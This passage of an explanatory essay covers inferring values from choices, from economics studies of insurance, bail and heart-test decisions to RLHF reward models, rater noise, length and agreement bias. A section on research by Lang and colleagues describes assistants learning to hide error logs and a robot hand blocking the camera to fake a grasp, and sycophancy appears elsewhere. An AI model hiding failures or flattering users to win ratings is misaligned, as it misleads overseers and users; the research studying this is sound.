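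In the original result, the underweighting of drug costs is the hardest part to explain by an omitted attribute. It appeared in all 31 regions that Abaluck and Gruber examined separately. To produce it, an omitted attribute would have to be related to each person's own bills under each plan, which rules out a brand's reputation because that is the same for everyone. The size of the loss is much less certain, and depends on a decision about brands that more claims data would not settle.

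### How strong an omitted attribute would have to be

When analysts can't record every variable, they can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much an omitted one would have to matter to overturn their result. A common informal version is to add the available variables and see whether the estimate changes. In the 2011 study, the weight on $100 of drug costs went from −0.213 to −0.117 when plan features were added to the model, then to about −0.096 with controls for brand, so the estimate appears to have stabilized.

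A steady estimate can be misleading, however, because added variables that explain very little could not have moved it much in any case. A better version also considers R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. For a linear regression,

adjusted estimate ≈ current estimate − δ × (fall so far) × (R²max − R²now) / (R²now − R²before)

Here R²max is the share of variance the model would explain if it included every relevant variable, and δ is how closely the omitted variables are related to the attribute in question, compared with the recorded ones. A δ of 1 means both sets are equally related to it.

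Suppose a study finds that people will pay $100 more for a plan without a deductible, but only $80 more once the analyst adds a quality rating. Adding the rating raises R² from 0.10 to 0.15, and a complete list of variables would raise it to 0.40. With δ at 1, the adjusted estimate is 80 − 20 × 0.25/0.05 = −$20, so omitted variables could account for the whole effect. If the rating had instead raised R² from 0.10 to 0.35, the adjusted estimate would be 80 − 20 × 0.05/0.25 = $76. The same $20 drop is much more reassuring in the second case because the rating leaves little for omitted variables to explain.

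A developer of value inference can use this calculation to show that a feature's weight is probably not due to a missing feature, but not to show whether the weight reflects what people want. People may pay $80 to avoid a deductible, whatever else the analyst controls for, and still be making a mistake.

### When no preference could justify a judge

Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants awaiting trial, partly by predicting whether they will come back to court. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks when such decisions can prove that a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes. A judge may have aims that the analyst doesn't know and may notice things in the courtroom that aren't in the files. Rambachan therefore counts a judge as making such mistakes only if no combination of permitted preferences and private information could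 make the judge's decisions the best available, given accurate beliefs about risk.

Without further assumptions, no judge can fail this test, because if every characteristic of a defendant may affect what the judge wants, any pattern of releases will fit some set of preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem similarly shows that any behaviour fits some reward function. The missing outcomes cause a separate problem, since nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court. A defender of the judge can therefore always claim that the detained defendants were the riskier ones.

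Rambachan needs an assumption for each problem. One, an exclusion restriction, is that some characteristics affect the judge's decision only through the predicted risk. For example, an analyst might allow that a judge treats defendants differently because of their race, but assume that a record of missed hearings matters only as a sign that the person may miss another. The other is that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

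An invented example shows how random assignment helps. Among defendants of one race with no missed hearings, a lenient judge releases 90 in 100, and 18 of those (20%) fail to appear. Nobody knows how many of the 10 detained defendants would have failed to appear, so the total for every 100 such defendants is between 18 and 28. A strict judge releases only 60 in 100, and 6 of them fail to appear. Because random assignment gives both judges the same mix of defendants, between 12 and 22 of the strict judge's 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, a rate of 30% to 55%.

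Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same race who have missed hearings before, and 60% of them fail to appear. The judge has then released these defendants while detaining others whose failure rate is at most 55%.

A judge's private information cannot explain this inconsistency. Let L be the judge's loss from releasing someone who fails to appear, and K the loss from detaining someone who would have appeared. The best policy is to release a defendant whenever their chance of failing to appear, p, is below K/(K + L). Courtroom impressions change p but not the threshold. Everyone released should therefore be below the threshold and everyone detained above it, and the same holds for the averages of groups that share the threshold. Here the released group's average requires a threshold of at least 60%, and the detained group's average requires one of at most 55%, so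 no single threshold fits both.

Rambachan applied this test to individual judges' decisions from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The figure is a lower bound because a judge can misjudge risk and still pass the test. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and these judges' beliefs responded too little to the difference between the two groups.

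The conclusion still depends on the exclusion restriction. If a judge thinks that jail does more harm to people who have missed hearings, perhaps because their lives are less stable, K differs between the groups and the contradiction disappears. A judge who also worries about new crimes could fail the test without misjudging anyone's chance of coming to court. Rambachan tried several versions of the restriction, which helps, but each is still an assumption about what judges want.

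Whether an algorithm improved on the judges depended on which decisions it replaced. Rambachan scored the judges' decisions and the algorithm's by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions. Replacing these judges' decisions only at the extremes of predicted risk, where they made mistakes, never made the worst-case score worse and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions made it up to 25% worse under some weightings. Outside the extremes, the judges may have known something the algorithm did not.

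### Patients whom doctors did not test

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) faced a similar problem when studying how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions didn't match the prediction. A doctor who doesn't test an apparently high-risk patient may have overlooked the danger, or may have seen something reassuring that is not in the file.

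Patients' later health can show whether doctors had good reasons that the data didn't record or made mistakes. Many of the high-risk patients they didn't test went on to have serious heart problems, and some died. If the doctors had had good reasons not to test them, most of these patients should have stayed well. The doctors also tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from it. Money could explain too much testing or too little, but is unlikely to explain both in the same hospitals. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

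Bad outcomes alone do not prove a mistake. A doctor may have left a patient untested because the patient was too frail to survive the treatment, and such a patient might well die soon afterwards. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared high-risk patients across shifts, since some shifts test more than others for reasons unrelated to the patients who arrive. If doctors were leaving out only patients who could not benefit, high-risk patients would do no better on shifts that tested more. They did better, which is much stronger evidence of error than the deaths alone.

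Giving these doctors the benefit of the doubt, as Benac and colleagues did with intensive-care clinicians, would have been a mistake. A model that attributed each skipped test to a good but unrecorded reason would have fitted these doctors' decisions well and learned to skip the same tests.

### Why the cause of a mistake matters

Even when an analyst has shown that people's choices leave them poorer or less healthy than they could be, the right remedy depends on why they chose that way. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, separate two kinds of cause. Frictions are obstacles to finding and using information, such as the time it takes to compare 40 plans. Mental gaps are errors in how people think about a choice, such as not realising that a plan's cost depends on which drugs they take. They argue that most studies of poor choices don't test which kind is responsible,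 and that the difference matters for both policy and welfare.

An insurance buyer may keep a plan even though switching would save them $166. If they would pay $200 to avoid the time and worry of comparing plans, keeping it is sensible, but they would probably switch if a website did the comparison in a minute. If they wrongly believe that all plans cost about the same, they have no reason to visit the website, and a letter correcting the belief may do more good. Moving them to the cheaper plan by default would save them $166 in either case. In one trial, people who received their own predicted costs switched more often and paid less, which is consistent with either cause.

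A friction, such as the effort of comparing insurance plans, is also hard to classify as a missing feature or a human error. Buyers dislike comparing plans, so a model of their choices needs a term for effort. But a machine that compares plans for them saves them that effort, so it should choose as if the term were zero. If a designer instead adds effort to the reward function as a general preference for familiar plans, the system will keep buyers on their current plans.

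### What a developer of value inference lacks

The three cases rely on different combinations of evidence.

| Decision | Outcomes the analyst knows | What varies almost at random | What the analyst assumes people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Cost under every plan, by calculation | Nothing | A dollar saved on drugs as much as a dollar saved on premiums |
| Release before trial | Court appearances of released defendants | Which judge gets the case | Nothing that depends on past missed hearings, apart from lower risk |
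| Heart tests | Later health of tested and untested patients | How much a shift tests | Better health for the patient, without needless tests |

The last column is the hardest for a developer to fill. Economists can call a choice a mistake because they decide in advance what at least part of the outcome is worth. A developer trying to infer someone's values starts without that knowledge. In the cup-and-laptop example, the developer could count how often coffee spills on the laptop, but the spills make the direct route a mistake only if the person minds them. Outcome records are more useful when everyone agrees on the goal but is unsure how well the person pursues it. Reddy and colleagues, for example, used tasks with known rewards to estimate users' beliefs about the controls.

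Logs of ordinary use rarely contain anything like random assignment. People choose their own routes, tools and tasks, so the situations they face can depend on what they value. Someone who cares about laptops, for example, may also keep a tidier table. The logs are also often short, whereas testing one judge requires enough of that judge's cases to estimate a failure rate for each group.

A developer who can arrange situations is better off. The designer who blamed habit thought the person had learned to go round a pillar at an old bench. Suppose a company trains new staff at two benches, one with a pillar and one without, and assigns people at random. The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the pillar can teach a habit but cannot change how much anyone cares about laptops. If both groups later take the long route on 80% of trips, the pillar did not cause the detour. If only those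 who trained beside the pillar take the long route, adding a laptop feature would be the wrong fix.

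## Human ratings used to train language models

Chatbot developers mostly have human ratings, and rarely have anything like a court record or a pharmacy bill to compare them with. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

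### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a beats b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

Here u(a) is the score of answer a. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1, so an answer that scores one unit higher than the other should be chosen 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

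Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. The 30% may have clicked carelessly, or they may be weighing a feature that the data leave out. A reward model that gives each answer one score represents both cases as the same gap between the scores, ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects ratings but never reaches the reward model. In its example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most customers are well off and prefer other content. The reward model is missing a feature, the customer's income, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gain a little, while poorer students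 may not find out how they could afford college.

The term "hidden context" also covers human error. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply it to random lapses in a rater's judgement and to ratings that people gave under different instructions. Finding hidden context in a dataset therefore does not show whether to add missing features or correct for human error.

### Why training works like a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly paired answers, training ranks the answers by their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others, on average. The table shows how much three groups of raters value each of three answers from the proof.

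| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Forty percent of raters prefer B to A, and 90% prefer B to C. Counting a tie with itself as 0.5, B's average score is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C, so A's score is 0.57. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B and A is worth more than twice as much on average.

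Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, when it actually wins 60%. A developer who noticed this would know that one score per answer is not enough. But the misfit doesn't show what is wrong, just as a low β didn't show what was wrong with the robots' models. Ranking B first is a mistake if 60% of raters love A because it contains something they need. But if they love it because it flatters them, the 10 is inflated and B may be the better answer.

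Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. The votes split evenly, but B is better by 1 on average. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, the votes are the same, but B is worse by 1 on average. No method that uses only the comparisons can identify the option with the higher average value in both cases.

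Ordinary carelessness does less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden influences are independent and equally variable for every answer, training generally ranks the answers by their average value. In the table, the influences are not equally variable, since raters disagree much more about A than about B or C.

### Predicting a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

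P(a beats b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as ratings accumulate. To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers and not from the spread within each one.

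They tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts alone often showed which instruction the raters had followed, so the team had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

| Training data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten scores |
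|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² fell when the team mixed the instructions, so the method detected a hidden variable that nobody had labelled. A single r² value means little, however, because one version gave 0.53 for the mixed data and the other gave 0.53 for data with only one instruction. Erratic raters can also produce a low r².

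The predicted spread also makes it possible to rank answers cautiously, using a score near the bottom of each answer's range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data ranked the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. The ten-score version with the cautious rule did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

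This clearly helps when the disagreement comes from a safety instruction. But the rule treats all disagreement as a reason to avoid an answer. In the three-answer example, the lowest values are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so a cautious system would pick C even though it has the lowest average value. It might also avoid mentioning the Pell Grant.

### Noise corrections and minority preferences

Many developers assume that disagreement is mostly error and try to correct it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1:

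P(recorded choice) = w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability that the true preference matches the recorded choice. A weight w of 1 means the record is right, and a weight of 0 means it is backwards. If someone picks an answer to which the model gives a 10% chance, the record has a probability of 0.1 at w = 1 and 0.9 at w = 0. The model can thus explain the choice very well by treating it as the opposite of what the person wanted.

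If the method could set each comparison's weight freely, it could explain away any misfit by lowering weights. It therefore assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from that assumption, so low weights go to the minority that don't fit. Missing features lowered the robots' β in a similar way, but this method discounts particular ratings, and often particular people.

Other methods make similar assumptions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to comparisons on which the reliable raters disagree, including "controversial" ones. For image generators, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) tries to limit the harm minority labels do in training.

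Estimates of how many human labels are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the figure at 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF. *RLTHF* (2025) reverses the human label wherever a model prefers the other answer, which affects 25% of the same dataset. Even when Siththaranjan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same instruction as the human raters, it disagreed with them on 37% of comparisons. Some of the labels these methods count as errors may reflect ordinary differences of judgement.

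*RLTHF* reports that a language model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals, and concludes that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. That may be true on average but false for some groups of raters.

Suppose a group makes 100 comparisons. In 80 of them its members want what the majority wants, and in 20 they want the opposite for a real reason. They mislabel 10% of each kind by mistake. The predictions of a reward model that has learned the majority's preferences will differ from 26 of the labels, of which 18 express the group's real wishes and 8 are mistakes. Reversing all 26 corrects the 8 mistakes but makes the other 18 labels wrong. The remaining 2 mistakes match the model's predictions and stay uncorrected, so the number of wrong labels rises from 10 to 20.

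After the reversal, every label matches the majority, so the share of wrong labels equals the share of real differences. The correction helps this group only if real differences are rarer than slips, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the correction.

By contrast, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority only on the comparisons where a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, usually a half or a third of the data. In the example, it would keep the same 26 labels, of which 18 reflect real differences but 8 are slips. The error rate in the training data would therefore rise from 10% to 31%.

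*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from using a single reward model when raters make no errors and all disagreement is real. Separating the groups' preferences during reward training raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Averaging can therefore harm a minority even when the ratings contain no errors. But a noise-free test favours separation, because with real raters each group's model would have fewer ratings and could learn that group's errors.

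In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how inconsistently each person rated similar prompts. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so filtering out inconsistent raters makes the data stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements, but the scale may contribute. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone with moderate views, whose scores can vary in both directions. The study does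 not establish whether the people it removed had good reasons for their lower scores, or whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

### Long answers and agreeable answers

Trusting ratings too much can also cause errors. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher. The extra length may add a useful explanation, but raters may also reward it because it looks thorough. In an invented example, the longer answer sometimes adds a step the reader needs and sometimes only repeats itself. The table shows how much extra score the longer answer receives under three policies.

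| What the extra length adds | Raters prefer the longer answer | Keep the whole effect | Remove the average effect | Remove only the effect of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed step | 80% | 1.386 | 0.490 | 0.981 |
| Repetition | 60% | 0.405 | −0.490 | 0 |

A system that keeps the whole effect will pad its answers, since repetition scores 0.405. One that removes the average effect, 0.896, halves the value of the needed step, and would leave that step out if a shorter answer had some other merit worth 0.7. The last column looks best if readers get nothing from repetition, but a student might find it useful.

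Experiments on correcting for length show similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a correction to reward models that developers had already trained to ignore length. For one model, the rank correlation between score and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441. In two other tests, it rose from 0.267 to 0.305 and from 0.296 to 0.305, though neither change was significant. For one of the models, the paper describes the change as slightly reducing an earlier overcorrection. Longer answers may be better on average, so the right correlation is not necessarily zero. A rise could therefore mean that the correction failed to remove the bias, or that it partly restored something readers value.

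Mathematics offers a firmer test because the final answers are right or wrong. *CoLD* (2025) studied reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. A length penalty alone made the solutions shorter but not more accurate, and could make them less accurate, probably because it removed useful steps along with redundant ones. Removing the part of the method that estimates length bias made the solutions longer while accuracy stayed about the same, which is good evidence that some of the extra length was padding.

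Two other methods try to separate length from quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) models how the reward model's score depends on length, then corrects for it. To check the result, it compares the reward model's accuracy on pairs where people chose the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they chose the shorter one. A model that favours length does well only on the first kind. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a method that discourages the reward model from relying on spurious cues won more comparisons than a standard reward model with a length penalty.

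Agreement with the user raises the same difficulty. Suppose people ask a chatbot to check their sums, and raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 90% of the time when the user is right and 50% when the user is wrong. If accuracy is worth x and agreement adds a pull of b, then

- user right: x + b = ln 9 = 2.197
- user wrong: −x + b = ln 1 = 0

Both x and b are therefore 1.099. Without the pull, raters would choose the accurate answer 75% of the time in each case. A system that keeps b will be about as likely to tell people that their wrong sums are right as to correct them. But a developer who removes everything that goes with agreement would also penalise the chatbot for confirming correct sums.

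The calculation works because someone else can check the sums and because it assumes that accuracy matters equally in both cases. Outside arithmetic, part of b may reflect something people actually want. A person who describes a bereavement may want sympathy more than a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Most patients probably want some comfort and some long-term help.

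### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they don't know what the system did to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user. The assistant can hide error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

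Training then rewards hiding failures. In an invented example, a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7, and not trying 0. An attempt succeeds half the time. A rater who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they rate the outcome at 0.1 × (−7) = −0.7, which is higher than the −5 for a visible failure.

| What the assistant does | Average value to the user | Average value to the rater |
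|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.7 |

Standard training maximises the last column and produces an assistant that hides its errors. The rater is mistaken about what happened, so the fix is to model what they believed. Adding a feature for a preference for clean logs would make the problem worse, because the rater has no such preference.

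Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, because the assistant's work looks better than it is. They also describe the opposite, overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse result in order to look good. For example, if a suspicious rater assumes that a silent log means no work was done, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. Suppose that what actually happened fully determines what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must then show at least one of these failures compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

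Modelling the rater's beliefs can help. If the designer knows that the rater gives hidden failure a 10% chance and values not trying at 0, the −0.7 rating implies that a hidden failure is worth −7, and training should discourage it. If the designer wrongly assumes a 20% chance, the same rating implies −3.5. Hiding errors then seems to be worth 1.25 on average, so the assistant keeps hiding them. If the designer doesn't know the value of not trying either, the ratings fit −1 for not trying and +2 for a hidden failure just as well as 0 and −7.

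Lang and colleagues call such remaining uncertainty ambiguity. They tested four small simulated cases in which the designer knew the rater's beliefs exactly. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four, while training that accounted for the beliefs led to the best action in three. In one of those three, the theory still predicted ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values.

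Nobody could write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler account in which the rater judges a few features:

rating = Σ (how much of each feature the rater believes is present) × (how much they value it)

In one experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes it only moved between the camera and the ball, and raters watching on video thought it had grasped it. If the designer knows the raters made this mistake, they can count the high rating as evidence that people value grasping, and stop rewarding the hand for blocking the camera's view.

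Ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If raters always believe that a hand near the ball is also grasping it, their ratings can show only the combined value of being near and grasping. One video in which the hand is clearly near the ball but empty would separate the two. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of the features people use. They suggest using large AI models to build a belief model broad enough to include the true one, but the proposal is theoretical and they ran no experiment to test it.

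*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports that human raters' beliefs about what an AI system can do significantly affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions changed those beliefs. Developers may therefore find it easier to inform raters than to model their mistakes.

### What repeated ratings and written reasons add

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when raters must choose one answer, a developer can learn only the overall split from anonymous ratings. The table gives three invented groups of raters, each of which prefers answer A to answer B by 70% to 30%.

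| Raters | Two different raters disagree | The same rater changes their answer | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time, at random | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A, 60% see no difference and guess | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Anonymous ratings can't distinguish these groups, however many the developer collects. Asking the same person twice can, because

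disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = τ/2

where τ measures how much raters differ in their lasting tendencies to prefer A or B. It is 0 in the first row, 0.84 in the second and 0.24 in the third. A "no preference" button separately shows how many people were guessing. The right response differs in each case: average out the noise, serve the two groups separately, or stop treating guesses as wishes.

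The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's lasting tendencies, so someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. The paper's worst-case guarantee also requires about 3,800 pairs of repeated ratings and 15,300 anonymous ones to be 95% sure of the right response to one comparison, when τ and the share of guessers are each at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. The paper's simulations used only 512 anonymous ratings and at most 64 repeats per comparison, but they included no human raters.

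People can rate the same content very inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Because the team selected these cases for their instability, they don't show how common unstable ratings are.

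Repeated ratings separate lasting causes from passing ones, but they don't separate a real wish from a lasting bias. A rater who always prefers the longer answer because they never read to the end is as consistent as one who values detail. Saravanan and colleagues accept that τ includes both. Ghafouri and colleagues add that one person may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal a problem with either person's ratings.

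Ghafouri and colleagues suggest methods for finding such differences in interpretation, including interviewing raters about how they understood the task. Asking raters to write down their reasons could reveal some of these differences with less effort. If a rater explains that they chose an answer because it mentioned a grant they need, the developer has a candidate feature. If they write that they saw no errors in the log, the developer can check whether the assistant hid any. But people who form an opinion when asked may also form their reason then, so developers still need to test stated reasons against other choices.

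## Testing in held-out environments

Testing a stated reason, or a designer's own guess, against other choices requires changing the situation in which the person chooses. A held-out environment is a situation that the designer did not use when fitting the model. Values and mistakes should respond to different changes. If a person goes round a laptop to protect it, they should stop when the laptop is gone, but if they do so out of habit, they should keep taking the same route. The designer can therefore pick a held-out environment in which the two explanations predict different choices, write down both predictions, and watch what the person does.

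### Moving the laptop

In the cup-and-laptop example, each repair adds 2.386 units in favour of the long route, one for keeping clear of the laptop and the other for habit. The table shows how often the person is expected to take the long route when the designer moves the laptop. The last column splits the 2.386 units equally between the two causes.

| Where the laptop is | Laptop feature | Habit | Half of each |
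|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the direct route (original data) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Removed | 27% | 80% | 55% |
| Beside the long route | 3% | 80% | 27% |

If the person cares about the laptop, removing it leaves only the extra metre to affect their choice, so the log-odds of the long route are −1. Putting the laptop beside the long route lowers them to −1 − 2.386 = −3.386. If the person takes the long route out of habit, the log-odds stay the same in both cases.

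Suppose the person makes ten trips without the laptop and takes the long route on three. Each of the seven direct trips is 3.655 times as likely under the feature explanation, and each of the three long trips is 2.975 times as likely under the habit explanation. Together they favour the feature explanation by 3.655⁷/2.975³, or about 330 to 1. The conclusion stays the same when β changes, although the choice of repair depended on β when the designer had only the original data. At β = 2, the feature explanation predicts the long route on 12% of these trips, and the evidence still favours it by about 106 to 1.

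The same ten trips are much weaker evidence against a mixture, favouring the pure feature explanation over the equal split by only 3.4 to 1. With the laptop gone, the log-odds of taking the long route equal the habit's pull minus 1. If the long route is taken on 30% of trips, the habit's estimated pull is 0.153, which leaves 2.233 for the laptop. But the standard error on ten trips is about 0.7, so the habit's pull could easily be as large as 1.

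Putting the laptop beside the long route is a more efficient test. A single trip by the long route then favours habit by 24 to 1, because someone who cares about the laptop would almost never go that way. To reach odds of 100 to 1, a designer would need roughly seven or eight trips with the laptop removed, but only two or three with it beside the long route.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

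The two explanations of the cup trips have few adjustable parts, so each makes a definite prediction. But a system with a flexible enough bias model can predict well in new surroundings and still be wrong about what the person wants. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019), which examined whether a system could learn a person's bias from data.

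In one example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student's error was misjudging how long the work would take. A system that instead assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing. It might even delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues replaced the assumed bias with a learned planner, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns the actions the person would take. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so they made three:

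- The person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
- The person is close to optimal.
- The system knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Algorithm 1 assumes that the person plans the same way in every environment and that the rewards are known for some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, freezes it, and adjusts the rewards in the remaining tasks until the planner reproduces the person's behaviour. Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated perfect agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Shah and colleagues also tried adjusting the planner and the rewards in turn, and skipping the initial training on the simulated agent.

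The demonstrators were simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares, with walls, seven squares that carried rewards or penalties, and some chance of slipping sideways on each move. There were six types: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated planner with inconsistent preferences over time, a short-sighted planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type came with and without Boltzmann noise, which made 12 demonstrators. The system received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

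Shah and colleagues tested the inferred values by planning optimally for the inferred reward function and measuring what share of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested prediction by moving the walls, keeping the rewards in place, and checking how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's next action.

| Method | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator | Reward earned, average of 12 | Actions predicted, average of 12 |
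|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87.3% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann person | 73.9% | 59.8% | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Algorithm 2, joint training | 88.5% | 63.6% | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Algorithm 2, alternating training | 86.2% | 62.8% | 85.0% | 60.6% |
| Joint training, no rational start | 2.6% | 72.4% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
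| Alternating training, no rational start | −4.2% | 63.0% | −3.9% | 61.0% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 98.1% | 25.7% | 71.9% | 24.1% |

Joint training without a rational start predicted actions best for all 12 demonstrators, but its reward functions earned only 2.6% for each of them. This uniformity suggests that the reward functions contained hardly any information about what each demonstrator wanted. The planner had apparently learned to predict actions without them. A designer who chose the method with the best predictions on new maps would have got one of the two worst sets of inferred values.

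The exact planner calculates the best actions directly instead of approximating them with a network. For the optimal demonstrator, it earned the most reward but predicted the fewest actions correctly, doing not much better than picking one of the five possible actions at random. Shah and colleagues caution that ties between equally good actions make high accuracy difficult. If the goal is up and to the right, going up first may be as good as going right first, and the planner's prediction counts as an error whenever the demonstrator picks the other one. A network can learn how a demonstrator breaks ties, which probably explains part of its advantage in prediction. Ties make the exact planner look worse than it is, but they don't explain why the best predictor earned 2.6%.

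On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming one when both methods used the same kind of network. The exact planner earned 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator but only 8.7% with the ordinary Boltzmann one, where its assumption was wrong. Algorithm 1 earned 91.4% with that Boltzmann demonstrator. But using a network reduced performance, since even Algorithm 1 earned only 86.9% with the optimal demonstrator. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, and recommend something between a fully learned bias and a fully assumed one.

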